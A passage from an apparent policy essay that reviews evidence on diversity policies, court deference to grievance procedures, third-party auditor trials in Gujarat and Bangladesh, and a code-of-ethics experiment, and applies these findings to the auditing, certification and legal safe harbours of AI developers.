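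The estimates for complaint procedures are also unstable. In the data up to 2002, white men's odds fell by about 4% after employers introduced a procedure, but in the data up to 2015 they rose by about 4%. This may be partly because the longer dataset lacks information on policies introduced after 2002, so a firm that set up its first complaint procedure in 2006 stays in the comparison group. This error tends to hide real effects, which makes the extension a weaker test of whether effects last than its size suggests.

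### How far the records show cause and effect

All these analyses come from one group of researchers and use the same 833 interviews. The later analyses have better controls and cover more groups, but they do not independently confirm the earlier ones, because any flaw in the interviews affects them all. The researchers also sampled only workplaces that were still filing reports in 1999 and had done so since at least 1992, so the sample excludes young firms and firms that failed before 1999.

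The most worrying flaw is that the study relies on memory. The typical respondent was a personnel manager with 11 years at the workplace, but the questions went back to 1971. Respondents could consult manuals and colleagues, and Kalev and colleagues dropped 102 workplaces that could not date at least one policy. They also repeated the analysis on the years from 1990 onwards, when memories should be better, and got similar results. However, this meant they could no longer compare each workplace with itself, which was the study's main strength. Wrong dates mix years before a policy with years after it, which usually makes the policy look less effective than it was. That could explain some of the weak results for training, but it is less likely to explain the large gains after committees.

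Employers can also adopt several policies at once. A new chief executive might create a committee, start a mentoring scheme and promote several women in the same year. However, workplaces had two or more of the seven policies in only 17% of establishment-years. The model adjusts for the policies the survey asked about, but it cannot adjust for how determined the chief executive was.

There are good reasons to doubt that employers' determination explains the whole pattern. If it did, women and black men should have gained after almost any policy that a determined employer adopted, including training, which can cost more than a committee. Early adopters, who were presumably the most determined, did not get better results than late ones. Employers also don't seem to know which policies work. Dobbin and Kalev point out that 87% of the settlements negotiated by lawyers who sued employers for discrimination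 included equal-opportunity training, though these lawyers had strong reasons to want results. If even they picked weak policies, it is less likely that employers' choice between committees and training simply reflected how sincere they were.

This also complicates the theory of symbolic compliance, because an employer who wants a policy that changes nothing has to know which policies those are. Many people expected diversity committees to produce only talk, so a cynical executive could have set one up for show and been surprised when it had an effect. Still, an executive who lets a committee from several departments inspect hiring figures accepts scrutiny that a one-day course does not involve, and that willingness may be a sign of a determination to change that nobody measured.

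Researchers can also test a policy's effect by pretending that a firm adopted it two or three years before it did. If women's share of management was already rising at that false date, something other than the policy must have started the rise. Most of the false dates in the 2006 study showed no significant effect. A stricter version of the test in the 2015 study showed effects before adoption for several combinations of policy and group, although Dobbin and colleagues judged that the overall pattern held. In 2022, Dobbin and Kalev allowed each workplace its own long-run trend and found the same pattern again. The broad contrast between committees and training therefore looks more reliable than any single estimate.

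Fixed-effects models can also mislead because they use early adopters as part of the comparison for later ones. If a committee's benefits build up over ten years, the model treats the early adopters' continuing gains as part of the general trend and subtracts them from the gains at firms that set up a committee later. The estimate can then be too low or, in bad cases, have the wrong sign. A weak average result is therefore not good evidence that a policy failed if its effects build slowly, as they would for a symbolic policy that gains substance.

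The committee effect still appears in the re-analyses, but it is smaller. In the 2006 study, black women's odds rose by 27% after an employer set up a committee. In the 2022 re-analysis, the rise was 19% using records up to 2002 and 16% using records up to 2015. For black men, the figures were 12%, 8% and 5%.

Finally, the share of management jobs is only a proxy for discrimination. Until 2007, the reports grouped together all management jobs above first-line supervisor, so a workplace could fill its lowest management grade with women and keep them out of the top. An employer could also improve its figures by changing people's job titles, though few workplaces in the sample showed the sudden jumps this would cause. The proxy is worst for policies meant to reduce harassment, such as complaint procedures, because the reports contain no information on harassment.

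The 2015 study's figures for black women are harder to interpret because workplaces had no black women in management in 71% of establishment-years. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researchers entered half a manager in those cases. They report that other ways of filling in the zeros gave similar results, but a percentage change for black women depends largely on the minority of workplaces that employed any as managers.

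### Safety teams, risk officers and staff training

Like a diversity manager, a risk officer at an AI developer has a specialised goal that competes with what everyone else at the company is paid to do. The employment records give some reason to expect that appointing a risk officer, or a committee drawn from several departments, does more than telling all staff to care about safety. But the interviewers asked employers only whether they had full-time diversity staff, and did not ask whether those staff could overrule anyone. The results therefore do not show how much authority a risk officer needs, or whether asking questions is enough without the power to veto decisions.

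Effects would probably be smaller at an AI developer, for two reasons. First, a safety team may have to ask for a delay while a competitor launches, whereas a diversity committee rarely asks its company to give up much money, since another qualified candidate can do the job. Second, employers fill management jobs all the time, so a small influence on each decision adds up over ten years. A developer makes only a few major release decisions a year, and a safety team could improve most of them but fail to change the most important one.

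The poor record of diversity training applies only partly to AI developers. If those courses backfired because managers felt accused of prejudice, there is no obvious reason for engineers to react the same way to a course on testing models for dangerous capabilities. But the diversity courses often changed nothing measurable when nobody followed them up, and that finding does seem relevant.

Company policies worked better at federal contractors, which were subject to outside review, even though most contractors in the sample had never been reviewed. An insurer or auditor with the right to inspect a developer's safety records might therefore influence the developer without inspecting often. The Reagan years suggest a limit, since companies may soon stop worrying about inspections that hardly ever happen or have no consequences.

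The economist Jonathan Leonard studied the hiring goals of 3,091 federal contractors and found, as Kalev and colleagues report, that the goals were far too optimistic and almost no employer met them. Yet employers who set higher goals changed more. Similarly, a developer that promises a demanding set of tests and completes only some of them has broken its word, but it may have done more testing than it would have without the promise. In both cases, the organizations that set demanding goals may also have been the kind that would have done more anyway.

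## Court opinions and laboratory experiments on policies as a shield

Dobbin and Kalev's records show that grievance procedures often preceded losses for the workers who might have needed them. An employer can still benefit from such a procedure if judges count its existence in the employer's favour. In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave employers roughly this defence in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, two cases in which women said their supervisors had sexually harassed them.

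### The defence that employers gained in 1998

The Court made employers liable in principle for harassment by supervisors. An employer has no defence if the harassment ended in a dismissal, a demotion or something similar. Otherwise, it can avoid liability by proving that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and that the worker unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered. A worker who never complained can therefore lose even if everything she says about the harassment is true.

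The rule sensibly gives employers a reason to set up procedures and workers a reason to use them early. But its effect depends heavily on how closely judges examine those procedures. In *Faragher*, the justices examined the procedure and ruled against Boca Raton. The city had a harassment policy but had never given it to its beach staff, including the lifeguard who brought the case, and the policy did not assure workers that they could bypass a harassing supervisor.

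A federal court in New York was less demanding in *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), which *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) uses as an illustration. Under the company's policy, the worker was supposed to complain first to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and the policy contained no promise to protect her from retaliation. She testified that she and several colleagues had been too afraid to complain. The judge acknowledged that she was supposed to go to this supervisor but ruled for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

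### How often judges accept a policy without checking it

*Leopold* shows that a weak policy can protect an employer, but not how often that happens. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tried to count such cases in *When Organizations Rule*. They searched a legal database for federal opinions on job discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and took every fiftieth, in date order, of the roughly 51,000 they found. If an opinion did not decide a discrimination claim on its merits, they used the next one that did. This gave them 1,024 opinions from trial and appeal courts. Law students with at least 100 hours of training then recorded how each judge treated 45 kinds of company structure, such as grievance procedures, staff handbooks and layoff plans.

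The coding has three categories for how a judge treats a company's policy, such as a grievance procedure. In the first, the judge only mentions the procedure in the background facts. In the second, the judge treats it as relevant by saying that it bears on whether the company discriminated. The third, deference, goes further, because the judge takes the procedure as evidence that the company did not discriminate, either without examining whether it works or despite strong evidence that it doesn't.

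In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), for example, an appeal court held it against a dismissed worker that he had not used the hospital's grievance procedure, even though the personnel director had told him using it would be "useless". The court also accepted that the hospital had dismissed him as part of a general staff reduction, although he was the only person to lose his job.

The coders did not classify a case as deferential if the judge gave the policy any real scrutiny, whoever won. In a 1986 case, a power company said its rule against employing relatives had prevented it from promoting a woman whose husband worked there. The judge found that the company had often ignored the rule for men and decided in her favor. In a 1997 case, a teacher challenged how his school district had applied its disciplinary policy. The court checked each warning he had received and ruled for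 the district. The coders did not assess whether judges who examined a policy had judged it correctly, so the count of deferential cases leaves out those where a judge looked briefly and missed the problem.

Deference became more common over time. Trial judges deferred to at least one structure in 20% to 30% of opinions during the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. In appeal courts, the coders found no deference before 1980, but they found it in almost 30% of opinions by the mid-1990s. Part of the rise may reflect the spread of formal policies, which gave judges more to defer to.

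*Faragher* and *Ellerth* cannot explain much of this, because the sample ends a year after the Court decided them. Judges were also more likely to defer in cases about unequal treatment, where the worker must show the employer's intent, than in harassment cases, where the 1998 decisions made procedures legally relevant. *When Organizations Rule* concludes that deference is most likely when judges must rule on something they cannot observe and when the worker lacks clout. This matters for AI because a court usually cannot observe how careful a developer was.

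### Deference and who wins

Krieger and colleagues used the same opinions to test whether employers win more often when there is deference. They counted a worker as winning if the worker won anything at that stage of the case, which happened in 43% of opinions. Their model adjusts for the worker's race, sex and occupation, the kind of claim, the stage of the case, the year and whether a government agency or public interest group backed the worker.

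Each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it cut a worker's odds of winning anything by about two thirds. For a worker with the average 43% chance, one such structure lowered the chance to about 20%, compared with about 19% for a structure the judge had examined and found adequate. Unexamined structures therefore protected employers almost as well as approved ones. Judges deferred to nearly twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

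The pattern was stronger among liberal judges, whom the study identified from the politics of the presidents and senators involved in their appointment. When judges deferred to nothing, a worker's odds of winning were about 1.9 times as high before a clearly liberal judge as before an equally conservative one. But each deferral cut those odds by about 80% before the liberal judge and about 50% before the conservative one, so after a single deferral the worker's odds were no better before the liberal judge. Krieger and colleagues suggest that liberal judges may be more impressed by the trappings of due process. The difference in the effect of deferral was about as large in a subsample of 450 cases but was not statistically significant there, so it is less certain than the main result.

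A simpler explanation for the main result is that employers with good policies may have better cases. A company with a working grievance procedure may discriminate less, and so deserve to win more often. The worker's lawyer also affects whether the judge examines a policy. If the procedure has an obvious flaw, a competent lawyer will point it out and the judge will probably have to discuss it. The policies that judges don't examine may then include many sound ones and many from cases so weak that the policy hardly mattered.

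The association remains when the study compares opinions by the same judge, so it does not come only from judges who usually favour employers. It also remains in the subsample of 450 unequal-treatment cases in which the employer had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. At that stage judges must not draw inferences against the worker, and Krieger and colleagues think judges are unlikely to break this rule knowingly to disguise a decision made on other grounds. They conclude that many judges use a policy as a mental shortcut for fairness without noticing. But a judge who thought the worker's evidence was hopeless might also mention the policy in passing, and none of the study's controls measures the strength of the evidence. The same problem affects the result for liberal judges, who may rule against workers mainly when the case is weak.

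Krieger and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether judges' deference causes employers to win. They argue that this is not essential to their theory, since employers who read such opinions will learn that an ineffective policy protects them, whatever the judge's real reason was. They are right about what employers learn, but this does not show that the policies change verdicts. The individual cases are better evidence that they do, though they cannot show how often this happens.

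### Experiments with identical evidence

An experiment can address the worry about better cases by giving everyone the same evidence and varying only the policy. *Presumed Fair* (Kaiser, Major and colleagues, 2013) reports six such experiments on white Americans, including three that used only men and concerned the treatment of women. In one, 66 white men saw a list of 20 male and 20 female job applicants with matching qualifications, and then a shortlist of seven men and three women. Half had read that the company's managers took a training course called "Fostering Women's Success", and the other half that the course was called "Fostering Employee Success". Those who read about the women's course rated the company as fairer to women and were less willing to support a lawsuit against it.

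The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Participants | What differed between the groups | Increase in perceived fairness | Effect on judgements of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 245 white adults | Diversity statement or general mission statement | 0.21 | Not reported |
| 66 white men | Training course on women's success or employees' success | 0.72 | 0.49 less support for a lawsuit |
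| 39 white male students | Diversity statement and courses or general equivalents | 0.66 | 0.92 less belief that discrimination occurred |
| 61 white men | News story with or without a mention of an award from *Working Mother* magazine | 0.64 | 0.75 lower rating of the claim's validity |
| 150 white adults | Diversity statement or general mission statement | Not reported | 0.39 lower rating of the claim's validity |
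| 53 white adults with management experience | Listing their own company's efforts on diversity or on the environment | Not reported | 0.79 lower rating of the claim's validity |

In the experiment on 150 adults, those who read the diversity statement also had less liking for the black employee who was suing. The clearest sign of mistaken judgment comes from the experiment on students, who saw pay records in which women earned 81% of what equally qualified men earned. Both groups remembered afterwards that the men had earned more. Those who had read about the diversity policies still thought discrimination was likely, but they rated its likelihood at 6.9 out of 10, against 8.5 in the other group.

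When people know little else about a company, a diversity statement may be reasonable evidence that it is fairer. In the largest experiment, the statement clearly raised perceived fairness only among participants who saw no promotion figures. Among those who saw that the company had promoted 28% of its white employees and 10% of its minority employees, the statement's effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The figures also had a much larger effect than the statement. This suggests that good outcome data can reduce the influence of a reassuring policy, although the experiment was not designed to test that comparison closely.

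The true effects are probably smaller than most of those in the table. An experiment on 39 people has a good chance of detecting only effects of about 0.9 or larger, and the biggest sample gave the smallest effect. Several results barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance or narrowly missed it. In the experiment on the magazine award, the increase in perceived fairness was no longer significant when Kaiser and colleagues put back six participants who had misremembered what they read.

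Later experiments extended the finding. Brady, Kaiser and colleagues, in *It's fair for us*, found that when a company offered diversity training, women also judged it fairer to women and were less supportive of a lawsuit, even though its hiring decisions had disadvantaged women. The effect is therefore not just men defending their own position. In the magazine-award experiment, the comparison group read about no award, so any praise might have helped the company. Kirby, Kaiser and Major (2015), in *Insidious procedures*, used a better comparison, an award unrelated to diversity, and still concluded that diversity awards make unfair practices look legitimate. These teams overlap, but *Multicolored blindfolds* (2017), by a different team, draws a similar conclusion about racial discrimination from three studies. A large preregistered repeat of the original experiments would be stronger evidence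 than any of these extensions.

None of the participants sat through a trial, where the worker's lawyer could have attacked the policy. The magazine-award experiment used a real lawsuit against the drug company Novartis. The company's lawyer had cited the award in its defence, but the jury found for the women who sued in 2010. The experiments show that a policy can change how people judge the same facts, which makes it more believable that policies affect verdicts. They do not show how much of the effect would remain after a good cross-examination.

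### Laws that reward AI developers for following a standard

Like Texas, Colorado wrote a defence for AI companies into law. Its Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, did not discriminate. A company that broke the law had a defence if it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognised framework for managing AI risk. The framework could come from government or a private standards body. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so the defence did not apply to private lawsuits.

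Colorado's legislators postponed the law in 2025 and have since revised it, so the original defence is useful mainly as an example of how to design one. It required a company to have found and corrected an actual problem, not just to have a policy document. But the other condition, following a risk-management framework, was procedural. A company can follow most of these frameworks by assigning responsibilities, keeping records and reviewing them, and still set its own level of acceptable risk.

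California's SB 813, as its sponsor proposed it in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury or damaged property could then cite the certificate in its defence. A judge could rely on the certifier's work without examining the developer's, which would be efficient if the certifier were strict, but if it were lax, the judge would only be deferring to the certifier's policy instead of the developer's.

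The main argument for such laws is that they reward adoption. Krieger and colleagues, who oppose the idea for employment, cite the legal scholars Susan Sturm and Orly Lobel as supporters of rewarding organisations that develop their own ways of complying. Such laws can also counter judges' hindsight bias, which makes an accident look more predictable after it has happened. Because of this bias, a developer that took every sensible precaution might still lose in court. Under a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects those who meet set conditions, the developer knows in advance what is enough.

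Whether the reward improves safety depends on what a developer must do to earn it. The developer in the earlier example can spend $30 million a year to cut the chance of a $2 billion loss from 3% to 1%. Suppose victims would win compensation only 60% of the time, because harm from AI is hard to trace. The developer's expected payout is then $36 million a year without the precaution and $12 million with it. Suppose also that a certificate costs $2 million a year and gives the developer a complete defence against these claims.

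| Legal rule | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with the precaution | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | $36 million | $42 million | Skip the precaution |
| Certificate for having a written policy | $2 million | $32 million | Skip the precaution |
| Certificate only for taking the precaution | $36 million | $32 million | Take the precaution |

A demanding certificate makes the developer careful where liability alone did not, but a certificate for a written policy leaves it careless and also takes away the victims' compensation. The certificate for a written policy can even make a careful developer careless. If victims always won, a developer without a defence would pay $60 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it, so it would take the precaution. It would stop once it could buy the $2 million certificate for a written policy. Even under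 the demanding certificate, people harmed despite the precaution get nothing.

The case against safe harbours is that courts may not be able to tell these certificates apart. The employment opinions suggest that judges often do not try, even with personnel practices that most of them have encountered at work, and tests of AI models are far less familiar. A legislature can also encourage good frameworks without offering a safe harbour. California did this in SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and lets the state penalise them for not following it.

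### What a court would have to examine

An affirmative defence puts the burden of proof on the company that claims it, but *Leopold* shows that this isn't enough. The employer there had to prove reasonable care, and the judge accepted its policy as proof. Krieger and colleagues want judges to let workers' lawyers obtain evidence on how a policy operated in other cases and whether it has ever been shown to work. They also want judges to be especially wary of relying on a policy before trial, when the worker may not yet have had a chance to expose its flaws.

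In a case against an AI developer, a court would need equivalent evidence on whether the developer ran the promised tests on the version of the model that caused the harm, whether those tests could have found the fault, and whether the standard covered that kind of harm. For example, careful testing of whether a model helps with biological weapons should not protect a developer when its agent deletes a hospital's records.

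Records of failed tests are probably the most revealing, because they show whether the developer fixed the model, delayed the launch or relaxed the rule. Similarly, a certifier's approval is stronger evidence if the certifier has refused to approve some paying customers. Test records sometimes contain trade secrets or information that could help attackers, so developers will object to disclosing them, but a judge can have an independent expert read them in confidence. A developer that refuses even that could still defend itself in the ordinary way, without the extra protection.

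## Randomised trials of auditors, enforcement and codes of ethics

A certifier's approval is of little use to a judge if the certifier mainly wants to keep its client. Researchers have tested remedies in real markets by randomly assigning firms to face a stricter auditor or a more persistent enforcer, in one trial at industrial plants in India and another at garment factories in Bangladesh. In a third trial, software developers only read a code of ethics, which made no measurable difference to their answers.

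### Why researchers draw lots

Assigning firms to groups at random removes the selection effect, because a careful firm is equally likely to end up in either group. The same is true of unmeasured qualities, such as a chief executive's determination, which the studies of employers' records could not rule out as an explanation.

A lottery balances the groups only on average, and a lopsided split is more likely when there are few firms. Suppose half of all firms are careful. If researchers split ten firms into two groups of five, the chance that one group gets at least four of the five careful firms is about 20%. With twenty firms split into two groups of ten, the chance that one group gets at least eight of the ten careful firms is about 2%.

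A trial also measures only the difference between what the two groups received. The law already required firms in both groups to have a yearly audit in India and a safety committee in Bangladesh, and most of them did. The researchers varied how these arrangements were checked or enforced, so the trials come close to testing what turns symbolic compliance into substantive compliance.

### Auditors whom the plant neither chose nor paid

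Since 1996, the most polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays a certified audit firm. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and the chimney, and sends a report to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years, may not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for false reports.

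*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about $480 on average for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The Board assumed the reports were unreliable and hardly used them.

The trial covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers picked the auditor at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat $900 whatever the report contained. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate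 half earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also sent the colleges to some plants under the usual system to check the auditors' honesty. The auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

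Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. These firms became more honest when honesty no longer lost them business, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, a small effect by the usual convention, and most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. They thought those readings were genuine because the plants had a record of violations.

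The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many of them remained above the limit. When the Board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for readings below one and a half times the limit. Plants seem to have cut pollution in response to honest reports mainly where they could expect a penalty.

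The trial tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay, because reported pollution jumped at the treated plants just when the bonuses began, but that timing was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, for example, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still attract customers despite the re-checks. They tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and brings benefits of $7,300. The colleges could also eventually start colluding with the auditors they check, and two years may be too short to reveal this.

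### Foreign buyers as enforcers

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 garment workers. The government then required factories with 50 or more workers to set up safety committees with equal numbers of workers and managers. Factory owners resisted, and the state did little to enforce the rule. In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) worked with 29 foreign clothing companies that had promised to enforce the rule on their suppliers.

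The buyers, who included Walmart, Target and Gap, acted through the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. A factory that failed to comply could lose all 29 buyers at once, and the Alliance suspended 179 factories in about five and a half years. This gave the buyers gatekeeping power similar to that of insurers where companies cannot operate without cover.

The trial began with 84 factories employing nearly 92,000 workers. The Alliance was introducing its committee programme in stages, so Boudreau could choose 41 factories at random to go first. The other 43 served as the comparison group and joined later. At the start, all but one of the factories that stayed in the study had a committee, at least on paper. The law required each committee to assess the factory's risks every quarter, but only 15% had ever done so.

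In the factories that went first, the Alliance gave two workers and two managers from each committee two days of training. The committee then wrote a schedule of everything the law required, and the Alliance had to approve it. For six months, the factory had to send proof within two or three days of each activity. The Alliance checked by phone, email and site visits, and warned that repeated failure to send proof would move the factory towards suspension.

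Three to four months into the programme, 56% of the committees in these factories had carried out a risk assessment, against 15% in the comparison group. Overall compliance with the committee law was 0.22 standard deviations higher. An index of safety conditions and awareness was about 0.15 standard deviations higher, mainly because the factories did better on a checklist of items such as machine guards and protective equipment. Boudreau found no sign that wages, employment or productivity fell.

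Records of harm can be misleading. A buyer that judged the programme by the official injury registers might have concluded that it made factories more dangerous, because recorded injuries rose by about a quarter. That rise could be chance, and it was in minor injuries, as one would expect if workers had become more willing to report them. Visits to factory clinics fell by roughly 15%, although only 62 factories had usable clinic records and the estimate is imprecise.

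Most of the benefit went to factories that were already well run. Boudreau measured management by how often managers held production meetings with workers and split the factories at the midpoint.

| Effect of enforcement, in standard deviations | Worse-managed factories | Better-managed factories | Clear difference between the groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | +0.08 | +0.36 | Yes |
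| Safety conditions and awareness | +0.06 | +0.23 | No |
| Workers' job satisfaction and well-being | −0.27 | −0.03 | No |

The trial did not randomise management quality, so some other feature of these factories may explain the pattern. But the pattern fits the idea that outside pressure works best when a company has people who can act on it. The fall in job satisfaction at worse-managed factories is harder to explain. Boudreau suggests that workers there may have learned from the failed committees that their employer was unwilling or unable to cooperate with them.

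The Alliance's records were also unreliable. Of the 36 factories that had taken part in the programme by the researchers' second visit, the committees at 13 had still not done a risk assessment, although the Alliance had recorded one at each. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. The threat of losing 29 customers was enough to change behaviour at many factories, but it also gave some of them a reason to falsify records.

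A few months after the intensive monitoring ended, the lead in compliance was as large as before, but the lead in safety had fallen to 0.08 standard deviations and was no longer distinguishable from zero. This result only partly tests whether compliance survives without enforcement, because the Alliance kept up its ordinary monitoring and could still suspend a supplier.

### A code of ethics with nothing behind it

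The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, publishes a code of ethics meant as a basis for decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined that they had just become lead developer at a fictional company. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. All participants then chose what to do in 11 scenarios about matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers.

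The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less whenever it detected an emissions test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would write software to cheat the test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen the code.

With groups this small, the experiment was likely to detect only large effects, roughly 27 percentage points or more among the professionals. It would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed one decision in ten. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the trial measured what the code added to that general statement. Earlier experiments in other fields gave mixed results, though several found fewer unethical choices among people who had a code.

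A short reading task also cannot show what a code does when an employer enforces it. Participants could not lose their jobs for breaking the code, and no manager was pressing them to deliver the cheating software by a deadline, so they did not need the code as a reason to refuse. McNamara and colleagues recorded what people said they would do, and coworkers, deadlines and the risk of dismissal could change their real decisions in either direction. The result is a good reason to doubt that publishing principles is enough by itself, but it is poor evidence about a frontier safety framework that gives somebody the power to delay a launch.

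None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, while some of the others would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of real scandals may work better than a code of ethics. But this comparison was not randomised, and students who follow the news may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Applying the trials to AI audits

The obvious arrangement for AI is the usual one in Gujarat, where the audited company chooses the auditor and pays its fee. The external auditors that six companies promised in the White House accord may well be hired this way, because the accord sets no standards of independence and sends the audit reports to a committee of the company's own board, as the National Law Review points out.

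Outright fabrication may be less common in AI audits than it was in Gujarat, because a well-known evaluator has more reputation to lose than a firm that sells $480 audits to textile plants, and because AI audits leave logs that others can inspect. But Duflo and colleagues point out that even in American markets with a few prominent firms, reputation has not been enough to keep reports reliable. An AI auditor can also please a client without lying, by running easier tests or by stopping when the first attempts find nothing.

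Paying auditors from a common fund would be fairly simple, for instance through a levy on all large developers. Assigning them at random is harder, because few organisations can test a frontier model and a new auditor needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need this kind of start-up time. Most importantly, the developer should not be able to replace an auditor because of an unwelcome report.

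Re-checking is in one way easier for AI than for pollution. A chimney's emissions may change in the ten days before the second visit, but a developer can preserve the exact version of a model so that a second team can repeat the test on it. It is harder, though, to decide which result is right. The auditors and colleges in Gujarat used the same standard procedure to measure the same chemicals, whereas two competent teams testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack may get different answers because one is better at drawing out the model's abilities. A bonus for matching the second team would then reward auditors for copying its methods, even where those methods miss something. It would be safer to pay extra for finding a dangerous ability that the other team can confirm.

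An audit's effect also depends on who receives the report. In Gujarat, it went to an agency that could cut off a plant's electricity, and the plants likely to face that penalty reduced their pollution most. If an AI auditor reports only to the developer's board, the effect depends on whether the directors are willing to delay a profitable product. A regulator, an insurer or a large customer could penalise the developer for a bad result, as the buyers did in Bangladesh. Publishing the report might also put pressure on the developer by threatening its reputation, although some findings would be too useful to attackers to publish in full.

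### Licensed private regulators

Some legal scholars and legislators want private bodies to do most AI oversight under government licence. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) sets out the best-known version. Gillian Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, and that industry standards let companies make choices about values that elected governments should make.

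Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government decides what result it wants, such as a low rate of accidents among self-driving cars. Private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits, devise ways to achieve it and must convince the government that their methods work before they get a licence. Every company in the regulated field has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can set rules, monitor the company and impose fines. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to encourage investment in better tools. A private regulator of banks, for example, might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems.

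AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several attempts by American legislators to have licensed private bodies, called independent verification organisations, certify AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such organisations to audit how they manage risk and report to federal officials. A Connecticut law passed in 2026 sets up a pilot with up to five of these organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. California's SB 813, which would have offered stronger legal protection, failed the same year.

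The essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers, so a strict certifier could lose customers to a lenient one. It argues that requiring developers to buy liability insurance would be better, because insurers risk their own money on their assessments.

The Gujarat trial shows that licensing certifiers is not enough to keep their reports honest. Supporters can point to Hadfield and Clark's plan, in which the government licenses private regulators, audits them and judges them by the results it asked for, so a regulator that sold passes to companies that hadn't earned them would risk its licence. But Gujarat also certified its auditors and could strike them off, and false reports were still routine. Before the trial, the state had no independent measurement that would expose a false report.

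Even with re-checks, the threat of losing its licence deters a certifier from giving false passes only if it can stay in business honestly. Suppose a certifier has ten clients, each worth $1 million a year in profit, and one will leave unless it gets a false pass. An honest certifier earns $9 million. A dishonest one earns $10 million, or nothing if a re-check exposes it and it loses its licence. Honesty is more profitable if the chance of exposure is above 10%. But if all ten clients insist on false passes, an honest certifier earns nothing, and cheating is more profitable unless exposure is certain. If the government assigned clients to certifiers, the clients could not leave, and certifiers would not have this reason to cheat.

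Assigning certifiers to developers, though, removes the competition for customers that is supposed to produce better methods in regulatory markets. A government could preserve some competition by giving more work or better pay to certifiers whose findings are confirmed when others repeat the tests. Certifiers would then compete to satisfy the government instead of the developers.

The other difficulty is measuring results. A government can count road accidents or fraudulent payments and withdraw a licence when there are too many, but AI catastrophes are too rare for this. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every case. Their plan looks strongest for harms that happen often enough to count. For the rarest harms, the government would have to check the certifiers' tests directly, which requires some of the technical skill that the plan assumes governments lack.

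### The missing trial on AI developers

No trial has randomised a safety standard across AI developers. A trial with only a dozen companies, six in each group, would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if it were at least about 1.8 standard deviations. That is roughly eight times the effect of the buyers' enforcement on compliance in Bangladesh.

A government or insurer could learn more from the much larger number of businesses that build products on these developers' models, by drawing lots to decide which ones get an assigned auditor first. The experience in Gujarat suggests a problem with randomising individual audits instead. When the colleges re-checked plants under the usual system, the auditors of those plants seem to have realised that it could happen again, and their later reports became more accurate. Auditors who know that someone may repeat any of their tests are likely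 to be more careful with all of them, which is good for safety but would hide the effect in a trial that compared one audit with another.

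## Before-and-after comparisons of voluntary industry programmes

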